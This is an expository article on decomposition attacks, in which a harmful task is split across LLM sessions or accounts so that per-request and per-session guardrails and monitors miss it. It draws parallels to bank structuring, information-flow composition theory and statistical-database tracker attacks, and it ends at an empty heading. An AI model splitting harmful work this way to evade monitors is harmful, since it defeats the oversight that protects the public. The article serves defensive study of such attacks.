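# Compositional security and harmful tasks split across LLM sessions

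## What a split-up task is and what a guardrail sees

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, refuse some requests, and the companies that run them add checks for harmful requests that the models would otherwise answer. A split-up task is one way past those checks. Someone divides a harmful task into requests, none of which achieves the harm alone, sends them to a model separately, and combines the answers. Researchers mostly call this a decomposition attack. Real attackers use it. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign against thirty targets that the AI company Anthropic identified by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

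Computer security researchers have long studied a more general version of this problem. Compositional security concerns whether a security property still holds when components that each have it run together or feed one another. Researchers have known since the 1980s that secure components can form an insecure system. The requests in a split-up task resemble such components. How closely they do depends on details, starting with what the checks on a language model inspect.

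### Turns, sessions, accounts and views

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. A session is a series of turns that share a context, so the model can draw on earlier turns when it replies. Each session belongs to an account, which is the identity someone uses to open it. A person can have several accounts or share one with other people.

A guardrail is any check that can refuse or block a request, including both the refusals that developers train into the model and separate classifiers that run beside it. A monitor is a separate system that reads the traffic and flags what it classifies as harmful, and a monitor that can also block is a guardrail too. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by its view (which part of the record it can see), its cadence (at which messages it gives a score) and its scoring function.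 The paper applies this description to the record of one conversation. The idea of a view extends easily to all the traffic a provider handles, where it means whatever part the monitor can see when it decides.

The narrowest view a guardrail commonly has is a single turn. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a guard model, a small language model trained to classify a larger model's traffic, which takes a short written policy, a user prompt and the response as input. It gives a verdict at every point in the response, so it can stop a bad answer halfway, but its input includes no record of other sessions. Anthropic's earlier Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for the incoming prompt and another for the output alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which judges each part of the output in the context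 of the full conversation, because some outputs look harmless without the prompt they answer. When the model itself decides whether to refuse, it has roughly the same context, since it reads the session so far before it replies.

Brown and colleagues assume that a guardrail normally sees the current session, so their "standard monitor" is a language model that scores only the current context. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that most services instead use stateless defences, which judge only the current request. This disagreement hardly matters if an attacker opens a new session for every request, because each session then contains only one request.

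Some providers also use monitors that are stateful in the broad sense, meaning that they keep evidence from earlier requests and use it in later decisions. Microsoft describes abuse monitoring for its Azure OpenAI Service that scores patterns in a customer's usage, such as how often and how severely its content classifiers have flagged that customer's prompts and completions. OpenAI lists model refusals, classifiers and offline detection among its layers of safeguards, and reports that for its Astra model it improved how the safeguards handle "cross conversation context". Stateful monitors can still miss a split-up task. If an account's score only counted flagged messages, and no request in the task was flagged, the score would be zero.

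### The definition

Pramod and colleagues write the harmful goal as h and the attacker's requests as a sequence q1, …, qk, and they require two things:

1. q1, …, qk together accomplish h.
2. No single qi accomplishes h.

Each qi is a fragment. Sun and colleagues define "together" more precisely. A task needs a certain set of operations, say {a, b, c}. Every answer the attacker receives adds the operations it supplies to a store, and the task succeeds once the store contains all three. So the task succeeds whenever one party ends up with the full set, no matter how much time passes between the requests or which account receives each answer.

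Condition 2 is weak because a request can fall well short of accomplishing h and still be objectionable on its face, in which case a check on that request alone would be enough. Experimental papers therefore use stricter conditions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which introduces the DecompBench benchmark, requires that no subtask be a harmful instruction in isolation. Sun and colleagues require that a classifier that sees only the fragment, with no history, *should* allow it. Their requirement concerns the correct decision, which may differ from what a particular classifier decided.

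Both works also require that a weaker model without guardrails be unable to do the whole task directly. Without this condition, the definition would include many trivial cases. Almost any task divides into small harmless steps, and if the attacker could do all of them without the guarded model, that model contributed nothing and its guardrail had nothing to prevent.

### Four deposits of $3,000

For example, a US bank must report cash deposits above $10,000 to the government. Suppose a customer splits $12,000 in cash into four deposits of $3,000. If the bank checks each deposit separately instead of adding them up, it won't notice that the total is above the limit.

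Lowering the limit on single deposits is a poor fix. With a limit of c per deposit, a customer who makes n deposits can pay in up to n × c unreported, so to keep that total at or below $10,000, the bank must set c no higher than $10,000/n. For four deposits, that is $2,500. The bank would then report every shopkeeper who pays in $3,000 of takings, and the customer could still pay in $12,000 unreported by making five deposits of $2,400. The lower limit still fails because the bank checks each deposit separately instead of the total.

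US law deals with this partly by requiring banks to add transactions together. Under *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. In *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003), the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers these rules, considered a customer who gave $7,000 to each of two agents of the same money transmitter on the same day. Neither agent knew of the other transaction, but the company knew of both, which totaled $14,000. FinCEN replied that the company had to file a currency transaction report.

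FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) explains that a bank need not add up four deposits made on four different days for the $10,000 report. Yet if the customer spread them out to avoid that report, the customer has committed an offence called structuring, and the bank should have systems to detect it. The offence can extend beyond any one bank's records, because it covers transactions at one or more institutions and on one or more days, according to the FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use. The statute, *§ 5324* on govinfo, sets a maximum of five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another law or the pattern of illegal activity involves more than $100,000 in a year. The customer's purpose makes the splitting criminal. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also prove that the defendant knew structuring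 was unlawful, but Congress removed that requirement the same year, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring* recounts.

The FFIEC manual warns examiners not to assume structuring when a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday, even though the total is over $10,000. The bank should first look at the account's history and the nature of the transactions. The $10,000 threshold is also a policy choice. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering higher thresholds that would take into account how long a bank has known the customer.

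A guardrail has a harder job than the bank in this example, for two reasons. The bank knows in advance to add up dollars, but the answers to a set of requests have no common unit, so someone must work out what they amount to. Also, when the total crosses the threshold, the bank files a report and still accepts the deposit, whereas a guardrail refuses the request, so its mistakes directly affect the user.

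### One conversation, several sessions, several accounts

The fragments of a task can end up in places that differ greatly in what they leave for a monitor to find.

When all the requests are in one conversation, a guardrail that reads the whole session sees everything needed to recognise the task, though it may still fail to do so. A guardrail that reads only one turn misses it. Pramod and colleagues study cases of this kind, in which three to thirteen requests make up the task.

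When a task is split across several sessions of one account, each context contains only part of it. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam et al., 2026) studies fragments that reach the model as separate requests with no shared history, so the connection appears only when someone links the user's sessions. The provider can already link them by account name, but whether its monitors do so is a choice about design, cost and privacy.

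When the fragments are spread across several accounts, the provider may hold all of them and still have no reliable way to tell which belong together. Sun and colleagues distinguish linkable groups from access coalitions. A *linkable group* is a set of requests that the service can connect through accounts, timing and other metadata. An *access coalition* is the party that actually pools the answers. A coalition can spread its requests over many linkable groups, so a monitor that adds up evidence by linkable group can split one attack into pieces too small to notice. A linkable group can also contain more than one coalition, as when several people share an account, and the monitor can then mistake unrelated people's requests for a single attack.

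Sending the fragments to different providers makes the task even harder to detect, because no company has all of them in its logs. Similarly, a customer might deposit $3,000 at each of four banks. The law against structuring still applies, but no single bank can see the total.

### Two meanings of "safety"

In the theory of computer systems, a trace is the record of everything a system does in one run, and a safety property is a requirement that some specified bad event never occurs in a trace. In ordinary speech, a system is safe if no harm results from it. A system can easily be safe in one sense but not the other, and split-up tasks are a good example.

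Take three requirements that a provider might adopt against a harm h:

- No single reply contains everything that h needs.
- No account ever receives, over all its sessions, everything that h needs.
- No person ever obtains everything that h needs.

The first is a safety property, and by condition 2 of the definition, a split-up task never violates it. A provider could therefore prove that its system has this property and people could still be harmed. The second is also a safety property, but of a longer trace. An attacker with one account violates it at an identifiable turn, the one that delivers the last missing piece, but an attacker with two accounts can avoid violating it. The third is closest to what people want, but it is not a property of the provider's trace, because the attacker pools the answers on their own computer, which leaves no event in the record.

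The reverse mismatch also occurs. A student might collect every piece over a year of coursework and do nothing with them, which breaks the second requirement but harms no one. Someone also has to write the list of bad events, and Pramod and colleagues point out that the full set of harmful intents is unknowable in advance, so any specification that a monitor enforces is incomplete. A guard model's "safe" label means only that this reply, to this prompt, does not fall under the policy the model was given.

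### Two questions

A guardrail can pass a fragment of a split-up task for two reasons, and the theory of composition explains only the second. First, the fragment may have contained enough to justify a refusal, and the guardrail misjudged it. A better classifier with the same view would fix that. Second, honest users may send the very same request, in which case no classifier that sees only that request can treat the attacker and the honest user differently. Experiments do not always separate these compositional misses from errors of judgment. Mehta and colleagues select fragments that a particular judge accepted, while Sun and colleagues start from fragments that any such judge ought to accept.

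The theory alone does not show that someone should judge the pieces together. One fragment is too little to judge by, but a larger set may be too little as well, especially when the provider cannot tell which requests come from the same person. Even where the larger set would be enough, judging it might do more harm than it prevents, through false accusations and lost privacy, or a less harmful measure might work as well. The examiners' caution about two deposits of $9,900 applies even more strongly to text, because looking at more requests also takes in more honest users whose unrelated requests happen to fit together.

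## Secure components that form an insecure system: results on information flow

The theory of composition grew out of work on computers that hold secrets. Suppose a military computer serves some users who may read secret files and others who may not. Theorists call the first group High users and the second group Low users, and they want Low users to learn nothing about what High users do.

### Noninterference

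Early security models set rules for access to files. In the Bell–La Padula model of 1976, as Alvim recounts in *Formal Approaches to Information Hiding* (2011), untrusted programs could not read files above their level or write to files below it, but secrets could still get out. For example, a Low user could send a file to a High user, who can then decide whether the Low user keeps permission to write to it. To send a 0, the High user withdraws the permission, and to send a 1, leaves it in place. The Low user learns the bit by trying to write to the file.

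Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined security by its outcome instead. They model a system as a machine that changes state with each command and shows each user an output that depends on the state. Let w be a sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who issued it. Let purge(w) be the same sequence without the High users' commands. High users do not interfere with Low users if, for every sequence w and every Low user u,

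output to u after w = output to u after purge(w).

UC Davis' *Lecture 12, April 24* (2026) illustrates this with a machine that stores one High bit and one Low bit, initially 0 and 1. The command xor1 flips a bit and xor0 leaves it unchanged. In a faulty version, every command acts on both bits. If a High user enters xor0, a Low user enters xor1 and the High user then enters xor1, the Low bit stays at 1, changes to 0, then returns to 1. Without the High user's commands, it ends at 0. The Low user sees this difference, so the machine fails. If each user's commands act only on the bit at that user's level, the Low bit ends at 0 in both cases, and removing the High user's commands from any other sequence also makes no difference to what the Low user sees.

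Nobody can test every sequence, but there is a shortcut. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, proves a version of Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem", which reduces the problem to conditions on single steps. For each user, the engineer groups together the states that look alike to that user. The machine is secure if:

1. states that look alike to a user give that user the same outputs;
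2. any command takes two states that look alike to a user to two states that still look alike;
3. a High command never changes how the state looks to a Low user.

The proof is by induction on the length of the sequence, so step-by-step checks can sometimes guarantee a property of the whole run. They succeed here because the conditions refer to the machine's state, which includes any lasting effects of earlier commands.

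### When the same commands can give different outputs

The definition of noninterference assumes that a sequence of commands always has the same outcome. In many real systems the outcome can vary, because messages arrive in varying order or programs use random numbers. Two runs of such a system can then differ even if no High user did anything.

Sutherland's nondeducibility (1986) therefore asks what a Low user could work out from one run. In its strictest form, every possible sequence of High inputs must be compatible with everything that a Low user might see. McCullough's generalized noninterference is a related condition for systems of this kind. Halpern and Petride (2018), in *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions*, state it in terms of traces. For any two traces s and t of the system, there must be a third trace of the system with

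- the same Low inputs and outputs as s, and
- the same High inputs as t.

The third trace may have any High outputs. So whatever a Low user sees, the High users could have entered anything they are ever able to enter.

These definitions are possibilistic, meaning that they depend on what could have happened and not on how likely it was. UC Davis' lecture gives an example in which a Low user runs a program that prints characters from a High user's file, with a random character wherever the file is blank. If the output reads "This is right", the Low user can't rule out chance, but in practice anyone would conclude that the words are in the file. Alvim raises the same objection to nondeducibility, because one secret may be far more likely than the rest even when a Low user can't rule any of them out.

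### Two secure machines and one leak

Engineers usually build a large system in parts and would like to verify each part separately. In *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and another paper in 1988, McCullough found that parts that each meet a definition of security can form a system that does not meet it when they exchange messages. This is true of several of the standard definitions, including nondeducibility and generalized noninterference.

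Even deterministic programs can fail in this way if they sometimes have to wait for each other. In an example from a UC Davis lecture, Louie and Dewey are Low programs and Hughie is a High program. Louie and Dewey take no input, so no secret can affect them. Hughie produces no output, so it can't reveal anything. Each program satisfies noninterference.

Two programs, Louie and Dewey, each send messages to Hughie through their own one-message buffer. Louie sends two messages and then writes a 0 where everyone can read it. Dewey does the same but writes a 1. Both get stuck on their second message because the first still fills the buffer. Hughie reads a secret bit, then collects Louie's first message if the bit is 0 or Dewey's if it is 1. Only the program whose buffer Hughie has emptied can continue, so the public bit equals the secret bit.

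As Mantel notes in *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (2002), a system that can refuse an input can leak information by refusing it. Theorists often avoid this problem by assuming that every system accepts every input at any time. Generalized noninterference can fail even under this assumption, as McCullough's parity example shows.

UC Davis presents the example with two systems called cat and dog. Each counts the High messages that it has received and sent, and at some point publishes a Low bit: 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd. To make the argument exact, suppose that they work as follows:

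- cat receives High messages on its left and right, and sends High messages only to the right, at arbitrary times. At some arbitrary moment it stops counting, sends a Low message called stop_count to the right and publishes its bit.
- dog receives and sends High messages only on its left, also at arbitrary times. It stops counting and publishes its bit when stop_count arrives from the left.

On its own, cat satisfies generalized noninterference. If it has received four High messages, it publishes 0 when it has sent an even number and 1 when it has sent an odd number, and both are possible. If it has received five, the bits are swapped, and both are still possible. A Low user who sees the bit therefore learns nothing about what cat received. The same argument works for dog.

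Now connect cat's right side to dog's left side. Whenever one of them sends a High message, the other receives it, so both count it. Let m be the number of High messages that pass between them and n the number that reach cat from outside. If no message is in transit when the counting stops,

cat's count = m + n, and dog's count = m.

With m = 3 and n = 0, both counts are 3 and both bits are 1. With m = 3 and n = 1, cat's count is 4, so cat publishes 0 and dog publishes 1. In general the two bits differ exactly when n is odd. A Low user who compares them learns whether an odd number of High messages came from outside, and if the bits differ, at least one must have come. (The lecture concludes that equal bits mean that none came, but two messages would also give equal bits.)

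Before the connection, cat's unpredictable outputs hid its inputs. Now dog also counts those outputs, so they cancel when a Low user compares the two bits, although neither bit reveals anything on its own.

### Restrictiveness

McCullough's solution was a stricter property called restrictiveness. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes it as a "hookup property", meaning that if every component has it, so does the system they form.

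Generalized noninterference allows a change in High inputs to be offset by different High outputs anywhere in the run. Restrictiveness limits when those outputs may occur. If two batches of inputs could follow the same history, and they have the same Low inputs but different High ones, then whatever Low users could see after one batch, they must also be able to see after the other. Any offsetting High outputs must come after the whole batch.

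The system dog fails this test. Suppose its count is even when stop_count arrives, so it publishes 0. If one more High message arrives immediately before stop_count, the count is odd and dog has no time to send another message to make it even again. It must publish 1, and a Low user sees the difference. The other system, cat, avoids this problem because it controls when counting stops and can send one more High message first.

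### A leak inside a single machine

Wittbold and Johnson (1990) found a different kind of problem with nondeducibility, which Alvim explains with a short program. The program repeats four steps:

1. It picks a bit x at random.
2. It shows x to the High user.
3. The High user enters a bit y.
4. It shows the Low user x XOR y, which is 0 if x and y are equal and 1 if they differ.

Whatever the Low user sees, y could have been 0 or 1, depending on x, so the program satisfies nondeducibility. But the High user sees x before choosing y, and can enter y = x to send a 0 or y = 1 − x to send a 1. The Low user receives every bit of the message correctly.

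This example is sometimes told alongside McCullough's, but it involves a single machine that leaks from the start, so it doesn't show a failure of composition. The fault is in the definition, which covers what High users might have entered but not how they chose it. Wittbold and Johnson proposed nondeducibility on strategies, which requires that whatever a Low user sees be compatible with every strategy the High user might follow. The program fails this test because the strategy "always enter y = x" always produces a 0, so a Low user who sees a 1 can rule that strategy out.

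Whether a property survives composition is therefore a separate question from whether it amounts to security. A composition theorem is of little use for a property that does not amount to security.

### Properties of traces and properties of sets of traces

A general theory of composition already existed for many other requirements. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider defined a property as a set of traces, and a system has the property if every trace it can produce belongs to the set. The safety properties in the previous section are of this kind. For such properties, Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport's composition principle lets an engineer use the components' specifications, including what each component assumes about its surroundings, to work out whether the whole system meets its own specification.

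McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, showed that the principle does not apply to the confidentiality properties above. A small version of his argument uses systems with one High input bit and one Low output bit, written in that order, so 01 means a High input of 0 and a Low output of 1.

| System | Traces it can produce | What the Low output reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A | 00, 01, 10, 11 | nothing |
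| B | 00, 11 | the High input |

Every trace of B is also a trace of A. If confidentiality were a set of traces, A would have it only if all four of its traces were in the set, and then B would have it too. But B leaks its input every time. Confidentiality is therefore a property of *sets* of traces, because it depends on what else the system could have done. The trace 00 alone doesn't show whether it came from A or B, which also affects what a monitor can enforce.

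Removing some of a system's possible behaviors can therefore make it less secure. A programmer who turns A into B only removes behaviors that the specification left open, so B still meets any requirement on single traces that A met. Connecting components also removes behaviors, because each component's outputs must then fit the other's inputs.

### Side by side, in a chain and in a loop

McLean noticed that many confidentiality properties have the same form. For any two traces of the system, these properties require a third trace that combines specified parts of both. He used this shared form to work out which properties survive which kinds of composition. In a side-by-side composition (McLean's "product"), the systems exchange nothing. In a chain ("cascade"), one system's output is the other's input. In a loop ("feedback"), the second system also sends output back to the first.

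The table shows what happens when both components have the same property. The entries for restrictiveness follow from McCullough's theorem, which covers all three arrangements.

| Property | What it requires | Side by side | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any High history, inputs and outputs, can occur with any Low history | survives | survives | survives |
| Noninference | Deleting all High events from a trace leaves a possible trace | survives | survives | survives |
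| Restrictiveness | A change in High inputs can be offset afterwards, with no effect on what Low users see | survives | survives | survives |
| Generalized noninterference | Any High inputs can occur with any Low history | survives | survives | depends on the systems |
| Generalized noninference | Any Low history can occur with no High inputs | survives | survives | depends on the systems |

The loop causes the trouble. Suppose someone changes the High inputs to the first system, and it offsets the change by sending different High outputs. In a chain, the second system receives these and may have to adjust its own outputs, but those go to the outside world and don't affect the first system. In a loop, they return to the first system as new inputs, which may require another adjustment, and so on. McLean points out that at every moment there may be two traces that fit together up to that point,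 even though no two traces fit together for the whole run. The combined trace that the property requires then doesn't exist.

In the parity example, cat and dog form a loop. If dog sent its High messages elsewhere instead of back to cat, dog could still make its own count odd or even, whatever cat sent it. Any pair of bits would then be possible with any High inputs from outside. The blocked buffers also work as a loop, because the sender learns that the receiver has read the message when the buffer empties.

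McLean estimates how much can leak in another example of McCullough's. Two systems pass High messages around a loop until a Low command makes them cancel any High message they are still handling. A system that has none may report "nothing to cancel", and McLean assumes it does so half the time. If there are no High messages, both systems report this a quarter of the time. If a High message is going around the loop, one of the systems must be handling it, so they never both report "nothing to cancel". A Low user who sees both reports therefore knows that the loop is empty. A malicious program on the High side can use this to send the Low user about a sixth of a bit per attempt.

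McLean also argues that the loop can create a leak, not just worsen an existing one. Each system might leak on its own, since a flood of High messages makes a report less likely. But if the systems are fast enough to finish each message before the next arrives, neither leaks separately, and the loop still does.

### Ways to make security survive

Separability survives every arrangement in the table, but requiring it would rule out systems in which Low activity affects High activity, although such effects are often harmless or useful. For example, a system that records everything Low users do in a High-level log fails separability, even though Low users learn nothing from the log. Noninference also survives, but McLean considers it too strict for systems that produce High outputs without High inputs, and too weak for other systems because it allows an added High input to change what Low users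 see.

Zakinthinos and Lee (1997), in *A General Theory of Security Properties*, looked for the weakest condition that still prevents any flow from High to Low. They start from what a Low user sees and collect all the traces that would look the same to that user. A security property, in their account, is a requirement on every such collection. Their "perfect security property" has two parts:

1. Whatever a Low user sees must also be possible with no High events at all.
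2. If a High event could happen at some point, given everything before it, then adding it there must leave the same later Low events possible.

The High-level log passes this test because what it records may depend on earlier Low events. Zakinthinos and Lee prove that composition preserves the property and that any weaker property permits some flow to Low users. Their definition of flow is possibilistic, so a system with the property can still leak information through probabilities.

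Mantel explains many of the earlier results with a single lemma. Showing that a composite system has a property requires constructing a trace of the whole from traces of its components, which he compares to closing a zip. Correcting one component's trace may disrupt the other's. Mantel uses the lemma to sort the known results into three cases: corrections to one component have no effect on the other, they have effects in one direction only, or they have effects in both directions. The last case, which includes loops, is the hardest. The lemma also led Mantel to a property that is weaker than forward correctability, an earlier composable property, but is still preserved under any composition. Earlier work had suggested that no such property existed.

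Composition can also add security. Mantel shows that a system can acquire properties that nobody has verified for its components. He also shows that an engineer can attach an unverified, even malicious, program to the High side of a secure system if the program takes no direct part in events that Low users see. For some of the properties, the program must also accept every input. So the engineer only has to verify the components that handle both High and Low events.

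In cryptography, Ran Canetti's universal composability framework (2001) makes composition part of the definition of security. It compares a real protocol with an ideal version in which a trusted party performs the same task. The protocol is secure if, for every attacker on it, there is a simulated attacker on the ideal version such that no outside environment can distinguish the two. The environment chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and can communicate with the attacker throughout, so it can represent any other programs running at the same time. Canetti proved that a protocol meeting this definition can replace the trusted party in a larger system without making that system less secure.

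The theorem guarantees only that the protocol is as secure as its ideal version. If the trusted party in that version would answer three questions for the same person, the protocol will answer them too. The theorem does not cover what that person can do by combining the answers.

### How a split-up task differs

The sessions of a split-up task exchange no messages, so in McLean's terms they run side by side rather than in a chain or a loop. Every property in his table is preserved when components run side by side. Without a link between cat and dog, their two bits would reveal nothing about High inputs, even to someone who compared them. But the answers to a task's fragments add up without any link between the sessions, because the attacker collects them.

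The attacker sends all the requests and openly receives all the answers, so there is also no High user whose secret gets out, and purging the High commands would delete nothing. A provider could label the complete harmful answer High, but the answer to each fragment would still be Low, and noninterference allows a Low user to read and combine Low outputs.

McLean's explanation of why composition is difficult doesn't carry over either. The requirement that no account ever receives everything needed for a harm is a safety property, which Abadi and Lamport's principle can handle. McCullough's systems lost a property when he connected them. Splitting a task across sessions instead leaves each session's guarantee intact, but those guarantees were too weak from the beginning.

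These information-flow results do not cover how harmless answers add up. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged this in 1982, when they listed the inference of unauthorized information from authorized information among the problems their approach left out. They called this the aggregation problem, and database researchers have studied it in detail.

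## Harmless answers that add up: results on databases and privacy

A statistical database answers questions about groups of people but is supposed to keep facts about each person confidential. For example, a payroll database might give out the average salary in a department but not the salary of its head. One person can ask many permitted questions and combine the answers to work out a confidential fact. Of the older problems, this is the closest to a harmful task split across LLM sessions.

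### Salaries by subtraction

Suppose a university database gives researchers the total pay of any group of three or more employees. One department has ten staff, only one of whom is a female professor. A researcher asks for the total pay of all ten, which is 600,000, and then for the total pay of everyone in the department except female professors, which is 545,000. The database permits both questions because they cover ten and nine people, but subtracting the second total from the first gives the professor's pay, 600,000 − 545,000 = 55,000.

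The database must also refuse questions about groups that include nearly everyone. Otherwise the researcher could subtract the total for 199 employees from the total for all 200 and learn the remaining employee's value. If there are n people and the minimum group size is k, the database answers only questions about groups of k to n − k people. Here that means 3 to 197, so groups of ten and nine are both allowed.

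Jan Schlörer had already described a version of this method that used only headcounts. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, found a more powerful one. Schlörer's method needs a new pair of groups for each victim, whereas theirs needs only one group T, which they call a general tracker. Any group with between 2k and n − 2k members will do. Let q be the total for a group and Q the total for everyone. For any group C that is too small to ask about,

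q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − Q.

The first two totals together count each member of C twice and everyone else once, so subtracting Q, the total for everyone, leaves the total for C. Both of the combined groups are large enough for the database to answer. The attacker can get Q by adding the totals for T and for everyone outside T.

Denning and colleagues illustrate this with twelve employees and k = 2, using the men as T. The victim, Dodd, is the only female professor of computer science. The men and Dodd together earn $119,000, the women, including Dodd, earn $90,000, and all twelve employees earn $194,000. Dodd therefore earns $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000. The same tracker works for every other employee.

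Raising k does not protect the records, and a very high k makes the database useless for statistics. General trackers stop working once k exceeds n/4, but by then the database refuses more than half of all group sizes. Denning and colleagues show that an attacker can still use a pair of trackers up to k = n/3, and that individual trackers usually exist even when k is close to n/2. Lowering the limit on single cash deposits fails in much the same way.

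Trackers are also easy to find. If n is at least 4k, a general tracker exists whenever the database contains at least 2k + 1 distinguishable kinds of people. The same variety makes a database interesting to statisticians. Schlörer calculated that if all values of each category are equally likely, often more than 99 percent of the possible groups are trackers, so an attacker can find one by guessing.

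The size rule measures every group correctly, so a more accurate check on single questions would not change the result. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) concluded more generally in *Secure Databases* that access controls of the time could not solve the problem because they had "no notion of a history of information already given out".

### Collections more secret than their parts

Military databases have a related problem, called aggregation, even when they give out complete records. It occurs when a collection of items has a higher classification than the individual items. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues use this definition, from Lunt (1989), in *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1996 review for the US National Computer Security Center. The standard example, also from Lunt, is an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is classified even though each entry is unclassified.

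Sometimes data is sensitive only in a particular combination. An employee's name and a salary figure may each be harmless, but knowing that this employee earns this salary is not. A database designer can protect the link between names and salaries by storing it in a separate table and restricting access to that table. This works because the designer knows in advance which combination to protect.

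The telephone book is a harder case, because the secret depends on how many entries someone collects. Suppose a database has 1,000 items, and any collection of more than 300 is sensitive. An administrator could divide the items into ten blocks of 100 and let each user read only three blocks. No user could then collect more than 300 items, but a user who needed a single item from a fourth block could not read it. An administrator could instead review logs of what people read. Ashby and colleagues point out that this detects collection only afterwards, and that a patient adversary can avoid detection by collecting slowly.

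Complete protection would require the system to track everything each user has seen and use it in every later decision. Ashby and colleagues write that the difficulty of doing so "has seemed insurmountable". They also describe a method from *Aggregation in Relational Databases* (Motro, Marks and Jajodia, 1994), in which an administrator names each "sensitive concept" and limits how many of its records one user may receive. The system counts the distinct records each user has received and refuses any question that would exceed the limit. It also recognises some equivalent questions. If everyone in Division A works in Building 1, a question about the division counts towards the limit for the building. The method is a stateful monitor of the kind a provider might want for split-up tasks, but it handles only single-table databases and a restricted type of question.

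This kind of policy also depends on someone naming the secret, which is difficult. Ashby and colleagues discuss a list of army units in which each entry is unclassified. If the secret is the army's fighting strength, the administrator could limit how many combat units a user sees, but the user might also be able to estimate it from the communications units or some other set. For the telephone book, it isn't clear whether the agency wants to hide its size, its special employees or something else. Some researchers consider this kind of policy fundamentally unsound. It is a compromise, since people need the individual items for their daily work and the agency can't classify them all.

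### A rule that depends on what the user has already read

Financial firms have a version of the problem in which the secrets are easier to list. An analyst who has seen an oil company's confidential plans should not advise its competitor. Brewer and Nash (1989), in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, turn this into a rule for computers. They group files by company, and group competing companies into "conflict of interest classes". A user may open a file only if, for every file that the user has opened before, either

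- both files concern the same company, or
- the two companies are in different conflict of interest classes.

Suppose a firm has files on Bank A, Oil Company A and Oil Company B. A new analyst may open any of them. After opening Oil Company A's file, the analyst may still open Bank A's but not Oil Company B's. If the analyst had opened Oil Company B's file first, the computer would instead refuse access to Oil Company A's. Whether a request is allowed therefore depends on what that person has already read, so the computer has to keep a record of who has read what.

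The Bell–La Padula model controls access through fixed labels on users and files, so it can't fully express this rule. In Brewer and Nash's example, there are three classes of three companies each. An administrator could assign every analyst one of the 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 permitted combinations in advance, but the analysts would lose their free choice. A manager who wanted to reassign a sick colleague's client would also need to know what each analyst had actually read, and the labels show only what each was allowed to read.

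The system must also keep a single history for each user. Brewer and Nash warn against keeping a separate history for each program the user runs, because the user could then read both oil companies' files by opening them in different programs. A guardrail that starts a new history in every session has the same weakness.

Keeping a separate history for each user doesn't stop two users from sharing what they read. One analyst might copy Oil Company A's plans into Bank A's file, where a colleague who has read Oil Company B's file could find them. Brewer and Nash prevent this with a second rule, which stops users from writing to one company's file if they can read confidential information about another. The rule controls only what passes through the computer, so it can't stop two analysts from talking at lunch. A similar rule couldn't stop an attacker from using a home computer to combine answers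 from several accounts.

### Noise and the cost of an answer

If exact answers reveal too much, a database can give slightly wrong ones. Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, discuss adding random noise to protect individuals. But in 2003 Dinur and Nissim showed that noise often fails too. As *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* explains, an attacker can recover secret information about nearly everyone in a database from noisy answers to a fairly large number of simple questions, if the answers are accurate enough.

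A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose each of 100 people has a secret bit, 0 or 1. For every possible group of these people, the attacker asks how many members have a 1, and each answer is off by at most 2. The attacker then finds any list of 100 bits whose counts are all within 2 of the answers. Consider the group of people who have a 0 but are listed as having a 1. The group's true count is zero, and its count according to the list is the size of the group. Both counts are within 2 of the same answer, so they differ by at most 4, and the group has at most four members. By the same argument, the list wrongly gives a 0 to at most four people, so it is right about at least 92 of the 100. This version needs 2¹⁰⁰ questions, but Dinur and Nissim's attack needs far fewer.

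Their work led directly to differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the answers. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. A method M of answering is ε-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S].

With ε = 0.1, one person's record can make any outcome at most about 10.5 percent more likely, since e^0.1 ≈ 1.105. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the US Census Bureau and large technology companies have used differential privacy successfully.

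Under this definition, the ε values of separate answers add up. If the database adds fresh noise to each answer, the probability of a series of answers is a product of one term per answer. One person's record can change each term by at most a factor of e^ε, so it can change the product of k terms by at most a factor of e^(kε). Twenty answers at ε = 0.1 therefore have a total ε of at most 20 × 0.1 = 2.0. This is a much weaker guarantee, since e² ≈ 7.4 and one person's record could make some outcomes more than seven times as likely. The database's owner can set a limit on the total in advance, called a privacy budget, and stop answering when the total reaches it.

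For long series there is a tighter rule, which *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) states. If the owner accepts a small allowance δ for outcomes that exceed the limit, the total cost of m answers is at most

√(2m ln(1/δ)) × ε + mε(e^ε − 1).

With δ = 0.00001, the formula gives a total ε of about 26 for a thousand questions at ε = 0.1 each, compared with 100 from the simple sum. For twenty such questions, the formula gives about 2.4, so the simple sum is better because it gives a lower total of 2. Under either rule, the owner knows how much the guarantee weakens as the answers accumulate.

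### Why colluding users must share one budget

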